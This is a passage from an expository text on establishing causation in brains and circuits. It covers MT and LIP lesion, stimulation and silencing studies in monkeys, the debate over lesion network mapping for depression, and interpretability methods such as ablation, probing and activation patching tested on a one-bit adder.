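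Other checks make it unlikely that the current simply pushed the eyes to one side. The direction of the required eye movement varied from site to site and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect became much weaker or disappeared when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In one case, stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, whose neurons preferred opposite directions, shifted the monkey's choices in opposite directions.

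### Why the agreement is strong

Each of these experiments could have contradicted the idea that monkeys judge motion using MT. The lesions could have left motion thresholds unchanged, or impaired vision for stationary patterns just as much. The neurons could have been far less sensitive than the monkeys. Stimulation could have had no effect, or made the choices more random without favouring either direction.

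The stimulation result is especially convincing because the recordings at each site predicted which direction of motion stimulation there would favour. If MT supplied only a nonspecific drive, we would not expect extra activity to favour upward motion at one site and downward motion a quarter of a millimetre away. The methods also have different weaknesses, so toxin lesions, electrode recordings and electrical stimulation are much less likely to mislead in the same way than correlation and Granger causality, which failed together on the chip.

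These results do not imply that all, or even most, motion perception depends on MT. Newsome and colleagues point out that they chose a display that would drive MT strongly and provide as little information as possible to neurons that are not sensitive to direction. In the recording and stimulation experiments, they also adjusted the display to suit each site. The results show what information MT carries and that the monkey uses it, but not how the neurons work out a direction from the signals they receive from the eye.

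### Recovery, training and fading effects

With daily practice, the monkeys with small lesions returned to their earlier thresholds within a week. In another monkey, the researchers destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere, and its thresholds improved after the first week but stayed permanently higher than before the lesion. Pathways outside MT can apparently partly compensate for its loss. If the researchers had waited a month after the injection to test the monkeys with small lesions, they might have concluded that MT had nothing to do with the task.

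An area's importance can also depend on what the animal has practised, as Liu and Pack (2017) found for MT. *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes similar evidence from researchers who disrupted parts of people's visual cortex with magnetic pulses. Before training, disrupting the human counterpart of MT impaired judgements at 40 per cent coherence, and disrupting another motion area, V3a, impaired judgements at 100 per cent. After people trained on fully coherent motion, disrupting V3a impaired both kinds of judgement, while disrupting the MT counterpart no longer had an effect.

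One explanation is that training changes which areas the rest of the brain relies on, though the connections between areas may stay the same. According to *No Effect of Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) Over hMT+*, earlier work on monkeys found that learning a motion task changed the properties of neurons in LIP but not in MT. All the monkeys in the original MT studies had trained on random dots, so the lesion results apply to animals with that experience.

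Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, looked for much faster changes. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes neurons sensitive to light. A virus gave neurons in MT a protein that silences them under red light, so a laser could suppress a small group only while the dots were on the screen. If stimulating such a group makes monkeys choose its preferred direction more often, suppressing it should make them choose that direction less often.

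Suppressing local activity with a laser shifted the monkeys' judgements of direction, in two monkeys at 23 sites, but the effect was small. On trials in which the laser reduced activity by more than about 45 per cent, the shift was equivalent to 2.1 per cent coherence. On some trials, the monkeys could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead of choosing a direction, and they did so more often when the motion was weak. Suppression shifted these choices in a similar way, as if it had changed the evidence behind both the judgement and the monkey's confidence in it.

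Selecting trials by how far activity fell could itself create such a result, because neurons fire less on some trials even without a laser, and monkeys may be less likely to choose the neurons' preferred direction on those trials. Fetsch and colleagues therefore sorted trials without the laser in the same way, and found a shift that was several times smaller and not statistically significant.

The effect of suppression faded over tens of minutes in each session. It was also largely absent when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the areas receiving MT's signals adjust how they use those signals, even within a single trial. If so, a longer experiment may make an area's real contribution harder to detect, although more data would normally make the result more reliable.

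### LIP and the accumulation of evidence

MT neurons respond to the motion at each moment, but a monkey judging weak motion does better when it can watch for longer. Some part of the brain must therefore combine the evidence over time. Recordings made LIP a strong candidate. Many LIP neurons respond when something appears at a particular place, or when the monkey is about to look there. If one of the two choice targets is at the place a neuron responds to, the neuron's activity rises as the dots provide evidence for that target and falls as they provide evidence for the other, changing faster when the motion is stronger. Just before the monkey looks at that target, the activity reaches about the same level however strong the motion is.

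This is similar to the diffusion model, a standard account of simple decisions. The model keeps a running total V and updates it at every time step:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + kC + ε(t)

Here C is the coherence, positive for motion towards one target and negative for the other, k is a constant, and ε is random noise with a variance of 1. The decision ends when V reaches an upper limit, A, for one choice or a lower limit, −B, for the other. In this model, MT supplies the new evidence at each step, and LIP holds the total.

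*Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task* (Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen, 2006) tested this by stimulating 24 sites in LIP in two monkeys that could respond as soon as they had decided. At 17 sites, the monkeys chose the target at the neurons' preferred location more often. The average effect was equivalent to 2.1 per cent motion coherence in one monkey and 1.0 per cent in the other. Choices of that target became faster at 16 sites, and choices of the opposite target became slower at 23.

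The current never caused an eye movement by itself, and it did not change reaction times when the monkeys only had to look at a single target. Stimulation therefore seemed to affect the decision and not just the movement.

Hanks and colleagues then compared LIP with MT. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) had already shown that MT stimulation speeds choices of the preferred direction and slows opposite choices, much like LIP stimulation. But if MT supplies evidence and LIP holds the total, the effects should differ in size, because extra evidence adds to the total at every step, while the effect of a push to the total itself does not grow. The table shows the results for the monkey in which the researchers stimulated both areas.

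| Effect of stimulation | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Change in evidence at each step, as coherence | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Shift in the running total, as a share of the distance to the limit | −1.2% | 16.9% |
| Increase in choices favoured by stimulation | 13.1% | 3.5% |

The 0.5 and −1.2 per cent are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in the fitted model almost the whole effect of MT stimulation comes from extra evidence, and almost the whole effect of LIP stimulation comes from a shift in the total. MT stimulation adds about 0.021 at each step. After 200 steps it has added 4.3, about a quarter of the way to the limit of 16.7, and the amount is still growing. LIP stimulation adds a fixed amount of about 2.3.

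Suppose that the dots have no net motion and the two limits are equally far from zero. If the total receives an extra amount m at every step, it reaches the upper limit first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−2mA))

which is 67 per cent for the MT values. If it instead receives a single push of size s at the start, the probability is

(A + s) / 2A

which is 58 per cent for the LIP values. This explains why LIP stimulation has a weaker effect on choices even though LIP is closer to the final decision. Differences in current can't explain it, since the LIP experiments used two to four times as much as the MT experiments.

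Hanks and colleagues also used the recordings to predict roughly how large the LIP effect should be. They estimated that MT stimulation was equivalent to about 5 extra spikes per second in each neuron. LIP neurons in the same monkey had gone from 42 to 69 spikes per second during a decision, a rise of 27. Five extra spikes per second would therefore shift the total by 18.5 per cent of the distance to the limit, close to the 16.9 per cent in the fit. In the other monkey, the same reasoning predicted 10.5 per cent, but the fit gave only 4.7. Hanks and colleagues call these predictions speculative, since stimulation may not add the same number of spikes in both areas, and they had no LIP recordings from the second monkey during this task.

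Even so, the stimulation experiments went further than any of Jonas and Kording's analyses of the chip, because they distinguished between two roles in a procedure, adding evidence and holding the total, instead of just showing that both areas matter. Hanks and colleagues could make that distinction because they had a model of the procedure and a task that measured both choices and reaction times. However, stimulation current can travel backwards along the fibres that enter an area and activate the places they come from, and Hanks and colleagues could not rule this out as the cause of some of the effects.

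### Silencing LIP

If the brain needs LIP to hold the total, disabling it should impair the decision. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from LIP and MT and then temporarily inactivated them during a motion task. LIP's activity again looked like accumulating evidence and was closely related to the monkeys' choices, but silencing LIP did not affect their decisions. The researchers' university, the University of Texas at Austin, explained in *Dr. Alex Huk publishes in Nature* that such signals may reflect secondary processes. For example, LIP might receive a copy of a decision made in other areas.

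Zhou and Freedman (2019) silenced LIP with the same drug, muscimol, and found only small biases, according to *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022). But researchers in an earlier experiment had cooled a region of parietal cortex that included LIP and found striking biases. Jeurissen and colleagues suspected that the drug had missed many of the relevant neurons and that other neurons had taken over from the silenced ones.

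The researchers first mapped the region of LIP whose neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. They then silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the two earlier drug studies had, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two lights had appeared first. In three monkeys, the researchers silenced the neurons with muscimol. In the fourth, they used a virus to give the neurons a receptor that silences them in response to another drug.

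During the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys were less likely to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In the motion task, the dots were on the same side as the silenced LIP, so the intact hemisphere processed them and the monkeys had not simply lost sight of them. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys were right on about 60 per cent of trials when the correct target was opposite the silenced LIP, and on 80 to 100 per cent when it was on the same side.

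The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by the 500th, although recordings showed the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the initial bias also became weaker from one session to the next. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but its dose varied between sessions, which could have hidden one.

Averaging over a whole session can make such an effect look small. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that silencing LIP reduces choices of one target by 20 percentage points at first, and that the reduction shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. Over a session of 1,000 trials, the average reduction is 5 points. The average would be even smaller in later sessions, when the initial bias is weaker.

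Compensation could explain the earlier results, but Jeurissen and colleagues have not shown that it does. They also mention other differences between the studies, such as the conspicuous moving elements in Katz and colleagues' display, which may have let the monkeys decide without adding up evidence over time. If compensation is the main reason, the largest biases in the two earlier studies should be in the first trials of the first sessions.

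It is also unclear what the silenced neurons had been contributing. Silencing them mainly biased the monkeys against one side, while the effect on their sensitivity to the evidence varied between animals. Either a shift in the running total or reduced attention to one side of space would produce such a bias. Hanks and colleagues suggest that these explanations may be compatible, if LIP keeps a map of important places that the brain uses both to direct attention and to choose where to look.

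### Sudden and lasting lesions

Compensation can hide the role of an area that normally contributes. Otchy and colleagues (2015) showed that the opposite mistake is also possible. Suddenly disabling an area can impair a behaviour that does not need it, because the loss disturbs other areas that the behaviour does need. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* cites their work as a reason to distinguish the effects of brief interference from those of long-term interference. Similarly, on the 6502, a register stuck onto the shared bus can corrupt numbers travelling between two other registers, even though the transfer doesn't need the stuck one.

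In a brain, such disturbances can spread in complicated ways. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that suppressing a small group of neurons with light produced mixed responses in the surrounding network. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two brain-imaging studies in which silencing LIP on one side changed activity in both hemispheres. In one of them, several other areas became more active when monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it. Those areas may have been compensating, but the increase in activity doesn't prove that they made the choice possible.

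After a lasting lesion, the rest of the brain has time to settle, so an impairment that remains is unlikely to be due to a temporary disturbance. The permanent rise in thresholds after the complete MT lesion is therefore better evidence that the monkey needed MT than the larger impairment in the first week. Recovery is harder to interpret, because either the behaviour never needed the area and the disturbance has passed, or the area did contribute and other areas have replaced it.

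The fading bias in LIP could fit either explanation, but two details suggest that the monkeys learned to compensate. First, the bias became weaker over successive sessions, whereas a disturbance that simply wore off within each session should have returned at full strength the next time the researchers silenced LIP. Second, two monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment, so the improvement was specific to the task they had been practising. This does not prove that LIP normally takes part in the decision, because the monkeys might have learned to cope with a disturbance elsewhere. The stimulation results make it more likely that LIP does take part, since exciting it biased choices towards a target and silencing it biased them away.

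Recordings and stimulation agreed, but they could not show that LIP was necessary, because neither method tests whether the brain can decide without it. When silencing LIP had no effect, the brain may have compensated for the loss, so those results did not show that LIP contributes nothing. The disagreement was useful because it led researchers to silence more of the area and to follow behaviour from the first trial. It now seems most plausible that LIP contributes to these decisions in an intact brain but that other areas can largely replace it, at least when only one hemisphere loses it.

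Similar activity in two brain areas does not mean that both do the same job. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, studied rats that had to accumulate evidence from sounds. Neurons in a frontal and a parietal area both showed signs of accumulating evidence, but inactivating the two areas had different effects on the rats' decisions.

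A more recent study, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, tries to separate the sources of a decision signal within a single area. Researchers recorded local field potentials from MT in two monkeys that judged motion, and from V4, another visual area, in two that judged shapes. They measured how well these signals predicted the monkeys' choices before and after silencing the local neurons. If a signal still predicts the choice when the neurons around the electrode are silenced, it probably comes from elsewhere, for instance as feedback from areas where the decision has already formed. The study attributes signals in different frequency bands to different sources, so some of the decision-related activity recorded in MT may not originate there.

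## Human brain circuits: lesions and stimulation that point to the same map

In the monkey experiments, researchers could choose which part of the brain to silence or stimulate. In people, they mostly rely on damage from strokes and injuries, and on the electrodes and magnetic coils that doctors use for treatment. Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places, so many researchers now compare what those places are connected to. Using this approach, one group found that brain damage and two kinds of stimulation all pointed to a similar circuit for depression. In January 2026, critics argued that such maps look alike mainly because researchers make them all from the same connection data.

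### How lesion network mapping works

Suppose that several people develop the same symptom after a stroke, but no two of their lesions overlap. A search for a damaged spot that they all share will find nothing. Lesion network mapping starts from the idea that the lesions may interrupt different parts of one network. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, this attracted researchers because it could explain how two distant lesions cause the same condition. By 2022, Joutsa, Corp and Fox could report that researchers had applied the method to more than 40 symptoms. It usually has three steps:

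1. Mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain template.
2. Look up that location in a connectome from healthy people, often 1,000 of them, who lay in a functional MRI scanner without a task. For each healthy person, correlate the signal at the lesion's location with the signal at every other point in the brain. Combine the results into one map for that lesion.
3. Average the maps of all the patients with the symptom, or keep only the places connected to most of the lesions, for instance at least 75 per cent.

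This connectome records which places in the brain rise and fall in activity together. Unlike the chip's netlist, it is not a wiring diagram, because two places can rise and fall together when a third drives both. The patients contribute only the locations of their lesions, since nobody measures the connections in their own brains.

If researchers know how severe each patient's symptom is, they can replace the average in the third step with a correlation. For each point in the brain, they test whether patients whose lesions are more strongly connected to that point have worse symptoms.

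### A depression circuit from three sources

In 2021 Shan Siddiqi, Michael Fox and colleagues used this second version to compare three sources of evidence about depression. The first was brain damage from strokes and head injuries, in 461 patients from five datasets. The second was transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the scalp delivers magnetic pulses, in 151 patients from four datasets. The third was deep brain stimulation (DBS) through surgically implanted electrodes, in 101 patients from five datasets. Some of the DBS patients were being treated for Parkinson's disease or epilepsy, and any changes in their mood were side effects.

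The stimulation sites varied a little from patient to patient, so the researchers could relate the connections of each site to the change in that patient's depression. They made one map for each of the 14 datasets and correlated pairs of maps point by point to measure agreement. Identical patterns would score 1, unrelated patterns 0, and exact opposites −1.

| Maps compared | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
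| All pairs of depression maps | 0.24 |
| Lesions with TMS | 0.28 |
| Lesions with DBS | 0.19 |
| TMS with DBS | 0.25 |
| Maps made after shuffling the depression scores | 0.00 |
| Maps made from patients' ages instead of depression scores | −0.02 |

The agreement was modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). Maps from different methods were as similar to each other as maps from the same method. The researchers then used 13 datasets at a time to predict how well stimulation had worked in the remaining one. The mean correlation between prediction and improvement was 0.22, which means the predictions accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between patients.

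Before comparing the maps, the team reversed the sign of every TMS map, because earlier work suggested that effective TMS and DBS sites have opposite patterns of connections. Without this step, the correlation between the lesion and TMS maps would have been −0.28. The choice is reasonable if the researchers made it in advance, but choosing the sign after seeing the maps would have given them two chances to find agreement.

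A conventional comparison of the locations, without the connectome, showed no agreement (−0.03). We would expect this if depression depends on a network with many vulnerable places, but also if the connectome creates the agreement.

### Ranking causal evidence

Kording, who had co-written the microprocessor study, joined Siddiqi, Fox and Josef Parvizi in a review of such evidence. In *Causal mapping of human brain function*, Siddiqi, Kording and colleagues (2022) score research designs by whether they can establish that:

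- the supposed cause came before the effect;
- the outcome would have been different without it;
- changing a different place has a different effect;
- a stronger intervention has a stronger effect;
- the effect follows when an experimenter makes the change deliberately;
- other methods give a consistent answer.

Each criterion is worth one point, and a design gets another half point if the effect disappears when the intervention stops. Scans of people at rest score 0 and scans during a task score 2. Targeted stimulation scores 5½, and a combination of several causal methods scores the maximum of 6½. The review cites the depression study as an example of such a combination.

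However, the depression maps also depend on the connectome, which comes from scans that score 0. Siddiqi and colleagues argue that when researchers combine two techniques, the more causal one determines the strength of the conclusion. This is fair for the claim that damage at a certain place contributed to a symptom, but less convincing for the map, because most of its detail comes from the connectome. Siddiqi and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that if many lesions share a connection to one hub, the causal evidence applies to the network and not to the hub. Testing the hub requires stimulating or damaging it directly.

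### Why unrelated conditions can share a map

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) made the critique in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They had noticed that published maps for very different conditions looked similar. The map for post-traumatic stress disorder, for example, had a correlation of 0.73 with one for cognitive decline during deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Across 102 maps from 72 studies, the average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.40.

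Their explanation begins with the connectome as a table, C, in which each row lists one region's connections to all the others. If patient i has a lesion in region ℓᵢ, the map for N patients has the following value at region r:

L(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ C(ℓᵢ, r)

The map is therefore an average of the rows that the lesions select. If the lesions are scattered, those rows are like a random sample, and their average is roughly the average of the whole table, which is the same for every condition. Suppose region H has an average correlation of 0.4 with the rest of the brain, and region Q has 0.05. Twenty scattered lesions will give about 0.4 at H and 0.05 at Q whether they cause migraine, addiction or no symptoms.

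Van den Heuvel and colleagues tested this with a published map for lesions that disrupt people's sense of controlling their own actions. They replaced the lesions with random ones 1,000 times, and the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original. They also shuffled the links in the connectome while keeping the number of links for each region the same. For an autism map, the shuffled versions had a median correlation of 0.96 with the original, so the specific connections had little influence on that map.

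The argument needs some adjustment for the depression study, which used severity scores. Apart from scaling, that version calculates

D(r) = Σᵢ zᵢ C(ℓᵢ, r)

where zᵢ is positive for patients with above-average scores, negative for those with below-average scores, and adds up to zero over all patients. Any connection that all the lesions share equally therefore cancels out. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reply that the result still has to follow the few broad patterns that dominate the connectome, such as large networks whose activity rises and falls in opposition. They found that nine basic features of the connectome accounted for 93 per cent of the variation within ordinary maps and 79 per cent within published maps that used symptom scores.

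They conclude that the published maps contain no substantive information about particular diseases. The stronger evidence for this is that 70 of the 78 maps with available lesion data did not differ significantly from what random lesions produce, even by a lenient criterion. The percentages alone do not show it, because the features can combine in different proportions for different diseases.

### The replies

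Siddiqi and Fox posted a reanalysis of their own data in February 2026. As Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, they concluded that the maps do differ between conditions and that the critics had misunderstood how researchers use the method. Siddiqi said the critics had not applied specificity tests, which compare lesions that cause a symptom with lesions that don't. *Lesion-related epilepsy maps to a common brain network* uses this design to compare 76 stroke lesions that led to epilepsy with 625 control lesions. Connections common to both groups should drop out of the comparison.

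Van den Heuvel and colleagues had discussed these tests, however, and thought them too easy to pass. They simulated sets of lesions that had nothing to do with any disease but overlapped to different degrees. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), 64 per cent of the sets with an overlap of 0.16 passed the usual combination of tests, as did 97 per cent of those above 0.25. A significant result may therefore show only that the lesions cluster in some part of the brain. Such clustering could be real information about a condition, but an ordinary lesion map might also reveal it.

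The problem arises partly because a connectome from 1,000 people makes even weak correlations statistically significant. In another simulation, the average synthetic lesion was connected to 64 per cent of the brain at a commonly used threshold. In *Reply*, Cohen and Fox (2020) had already acknowledged that the size of the connectome and the threshold were left to the researcher. Fox told Askham that his group had never published a clear recipe for the analysis, so readers could easily miss the importance of specificity tests.

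Researchers outside the two groups gave mixed assessments. František Váša of King's College London said that the critique raised important concerns but did not conclusively show that the maps contain nothing specific to a condition. He also pointed to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke. Janine Bijsterbosch, who reviewed the critique for the journal, found with her colleagues that maps based on symptom scores also converge across unrelated conditions. She thinks the critique stands but the shared pattern may be interesting in itself. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can repair a method that takes every map from one connectome. When Askham's article appeared in April, Siddiqi and Fox were still waiting for a formal response to their reanalysis.

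### Where the agreement on depression comes from

Several methods can agree because they are all correct, or because their results all pass through the same dataset, in this case the connectome. For the depression maps, shuffling the patients' scores helps to separate these explanations. Shuffling breaks the link between each patient's site and their depression, but leaves the lesions, the stimulation sites and the connectome unchanged. If the connectome alone made the maps agree, the shuffled maps should have agreed too, but their average correlation was zero, so the patients' scores must have contributed to the agreement.

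The datasets may have contributed much less than the detailed maps suggest. Suppose that one pattern dominated the connectome completely, so that every map looked like that pattern or its reverse. Shuffled scores would produce each version about half the time, so the correlations would average zero. The real datasets could correlate better simply because they produced the same version, for instance if damage connected to one large network tended to worsen depression and damage connected to an opposing network did not. The agreement among the three methods would then reflect a single choice between two options, and the rest of the map would come from the connectome.

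A later study of anxiety also suggests that high correlations between such maps are not especially rare. *Causal network localization of brain stimulation targets for trait anxiety* compared 451 lesions with 111 TMS sites and reports a correlation of 0.68 between their maps, with a p-value of 0.01. If the thousands of points on a brain map were independent, the p-value for a correlation that high would be close to zero.

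Mapping unrelated symptoms in the same patients is a more demanding control, because the lesions and the connectome stay the same and only the symptom changes. In their largest dataset, 196 people with penetrating head injuries, Siddiqi, Fox and colleagues made 28 control maps from other cognitive and emotional scores. The depression map from the other 13 datasets correlated at 0.54 with this group's depression map, and below 0.35 with each of the control maps. In a group of 100 stroke patients, the corresponding figures were 0.39 and below 0.23. This is the best evidence in the study that the agreement is partly specific to depression, but it does not show that the fine detail of the map is correct.

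Researchers could test whether the depression map's detail improves its predictions by comparing them with those of a much simpler map. The team showed that their map predicted improvement after stimulation better than connectivity to the subgenual cingulate, a region that researchers already used to choose treatment sites. A harder test would compare the map with the connectome's own dominant pattern. If connectivity to that pattern predicted improvement equally well, the depression map's extra detail would have no demonstrated value.

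For maps made by simple averaging, the most useful control is to run many random lesion sets, matched to the real ones in size and clustering, through the same connectome and count how often they produce an equally strong result. Changing the connectome is a weaker check. Cotovio, Faro Viana and colleagues (2022), in *Lesion network mapping of mania using different normative connectomes*, mapped mania with several connectomes, which can expose the peculiarities of a single dataset. But any two accurate connectomes of healthy people will have much the same hubs and opposing networks, so their maps could still share an error.

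Testing the method on random lesions would be useful even where doctors already know a good answer. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* describes eleven lesions in different places that happened to relieve patients' tremor. The method traced them to a circuit with a hub in one nucleus of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and surgeons already treat tremor at exactly that spot. The match is impressive, but van den Heuvel and colleagues list parts of the thalamus among the regions that appear in maps for many unrelated conditions. To judge the match, we would need to know how often the method traces eleven random lesions to the same nucleus.

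A clinical trial can test a map by using the connectome to choose where to stimulate, but not to measure whether patients improve. Siddiqi and colleagues recommend trials that compare stimulation of different circuits, because a comparison with sham stimulation shows only whether the treatment works, not whether the choice of circuit matters. For depression, doctors could randomly assign patients to receive the same stimulation at either a site where the map predicts improvement or one where it predicts little effect.

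## Interpretability's methods tried on a one-bit adder

Psychiatrists have no wiring diagram of a depression circuit to check such a map against. Researchers who study artificial neural networks know every connection in them, yet many of their methods closely resemble those of neuroscience. Petrucco, a neuroscientist, describes their field in *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* as "LLM neuroscience, no more, no less" (an LLM is a large language model). These methods are hard to judge on a language model because nobody has a full account of how the model works. They are easier to judge on a one-bit adder, where anyone can check every possible case.

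### The two toolkits

| In brains | In artificial networks | In the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Ablation | Hold a wire at 0 or 1 |
| Recording | Probes and sparse autoencoders | Read the wires for each input |
| Stimulation | Steering and activation patching | Give a wire a chosen value, or its value from another run |
| Connectome | Weights | The list of gates and connections |

Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, an average or a value from another input. A probe is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activity. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity using a few features from a large dictionary. To steer a network, researchers add a fixed pattern to its activity and see how the output changes. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run into another.

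The weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. They contain more information than a connectome, which shows that two cells connect but not how strongly, or whether one excites or inhibits the other. Chris Olah makes this point in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists reasons why his work on artificial networks is easier than a neuroscientist's.

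Most of the other reasons concern access. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and return later to the same neurons. Colleagues can study the same network, so a finding about one unit is easy to check. Researchers have also rebuilt a large part of one network from scratch and spliced it into the original, which comes close to Jonas and Kording's standard of replacing a part with a synthetic one.

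Researchers can also choose a neural network's inputs freely. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly. Patterns appear in the final image because they raised the unit's activity, although the image also depends on the constraints that keep it from becoming too unnatural. Jonas and Kording could not control the brightness of the pixels in their games in this way.

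Repeatable runs also matter. When researchers silenced LIP in monkeys, the resulting bias faded over a few hundred trials. A network with fixed weights does not relearn between runs, so an ablation has the same effect every time.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, adds that a neuroscientist can attribute an unexplained result to an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but someone who can see and change everything in a network has to admit that the analysis was at fault. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, recommend that interpretability researchers use methods from neuroscience and that neuroscientists use methods from interpretability.

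### Five gates and eight inputs

Call the two bits that the adder combines A and B, and the incoming carry C. The adder needs five gates:

P = A XOR B

G = A AND B

H = P AND C

sum = P XOR C

carry = G OR H

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. G is 1 when the column produces a carry by itself, and H is 1 when the column passes on a carry from the right. Kording's slides use the same three kinds of gate for their one-bit adder. With three inputs there are eight cases:

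| A B C | P | G | H | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Of the adder's three internal wires, P feeds directly into the sum and H has no path to it. A researcher who only records might start by correlating each wire with the sum. The sum is 1 in two of the four cases where P is 1 and in two of the four where P is 0, so its correlation with P is zero. Its correlation with G is also zero, but its correlation with H is −0.58, which makes H look like the wire most closely involved in the sum.

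A probe can mislead in a similar way. In all eight cases,

sum = P + C − 2H

A probe that reads P, C and H can therefore predict the sum perfectly, and it gives H twice as much weight as either P or C. The probe correctly shows that these three wires contain the information, but the circuit computes the sum from P and C without using H.

Ablation gives a better picture. The next table counts the outputs that become wrong over the eight inputs when one wire is stuck.

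| Wire | Stuck at 1 | Stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 sums, 1 carry | 4 sums, 2 carries |
| G | 4 carries | 2 carries |
| H | 4 carries | 2 carries |

P matters to the sum, despite the zero correlation, and G and H matter only to the carry. But forcing either G or H on makes the carry 1 for every input. Jonas and Kording only forced transistors on, and the equivalent test on this circuit could not distinguish G from H, however carefully someone measured the output. Forcing the wires off does distinguish them, if the experimenter records which inputs give a wrong carry and not just how many. Without G, the carry is wrong when A and B are both 1. Without H, it is wrong when exactly one of A and B is 1 and C is also 1.

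The third kind of ablation, replacing a wire's value with its average, makes little sense here because the average of P is 0.5, and a logic gate's output is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1.

The range of inputs matters as much as the method. If C is always 0, P always equals the sum, so a researcher could easily mistake P for the sum itself. H is also always 0, so forcing it off changes nothing. The researcher would naturally conclude that the circuit adds two bits and has a spare gate. A narrow task, like the single repeated operation that Jonas and Kording would have liked for their lesion experiments, can help isolate a function, but it can also hide parts that are used only when the inputs vary more widely.

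### Telling a wire from its copy

If we add a sixth gate, Q = A XOR B, and leave its output unconnected, Q and P will have the same value for every input. We therefore can't distinguish them by recording their values, however long we record. Any probe that works on P works equally well on Q.

To patch P, the experimenter copies its value from one run, the source, into another, the target. In the source, A is 1 and the other inputs are 0, so P is 1. In the target, all three inputs are 0, so P and the sum are 0. The experimenter reruns the target with P set to the source's 1, and the later gates recompute their outputs. The sum changes to 1.

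Eight possible sources and eight possible targets make 64 pairs. P differs between the two runs in 32 of them, and patching it changes the sum in all 32 and the carry in 12. Patching Q changes nothing in any of the 64 pairs.

Forcing Q on or off would also have shown that it does nothing. Patching also shows what P carries. A source with A = 0 and B = 1 has the same effect as one with A = 1 and B = 0, and the value of C in the source makes no difference. P therefore carries only one fact to the later gates, whether A and B differ. An experimenter who didn't know the formula for P could work this out from the pattern of effects.

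A weakness of patching is that it can create states that never occur in normal operation. In 8 of the 32 pairs that change the sum, A and B are both 1 in the target, so the patch makes P 1 while G is also 1. This cannot normally happen, because two bits cannot differ and both be 1. The adder's gates still work normally with this combination, but a neural network might respond to an unfamiliar combination in a way that reveals little about its normal behaviour, as a brain may under strong stimulation.

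Researchers often combine patching with sparse autoencoders. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein gave maths problems to two language models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, sometimes prompting them to reason step by step. They copied a small set of features from the step-by-step runs into runs without that prompt. This significantly raised the log-probability of the answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. This is evidence that the features influence the larger model's answers, but not that they are the steps of a calculation.

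A stricter test of understanding a circuit is to make it do something else. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) proposes that someone who claims to understand a circuit should have a short description of it from which they can identify the smallest set of changes needed to produce a new behaviour. Requiring a short description rules out brute-force simulation, and requiring small changes rules out replacing the whole circuit.

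Suppose that the new behaviour is to subtract B and C from A. The difference bit turns out to follow the same formula as the sum, so P and the sum can stay as they are. Only the carry has to become a borrow, which takes two changes:

G = (NOT A) AND B

H = (NOT P) AND C

No change to a single gate is enough. Someone who knew what G and H contribute could find both changes by hand, but would have little idea where to start with only the ablation table. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind, but particular ones can still be solved, and they work through several simple examples.

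### From five gates to 3,510 transistors

Nobody appears to have published a test of probes, activation patching or sparse autoencoders on the 6502. Wang and Kording reversed one transistor at a time, which is close to ablation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* uses related ideas but starts from a description of the instructions. We can therefore only reason about how the full toolkit would perform on the chip.

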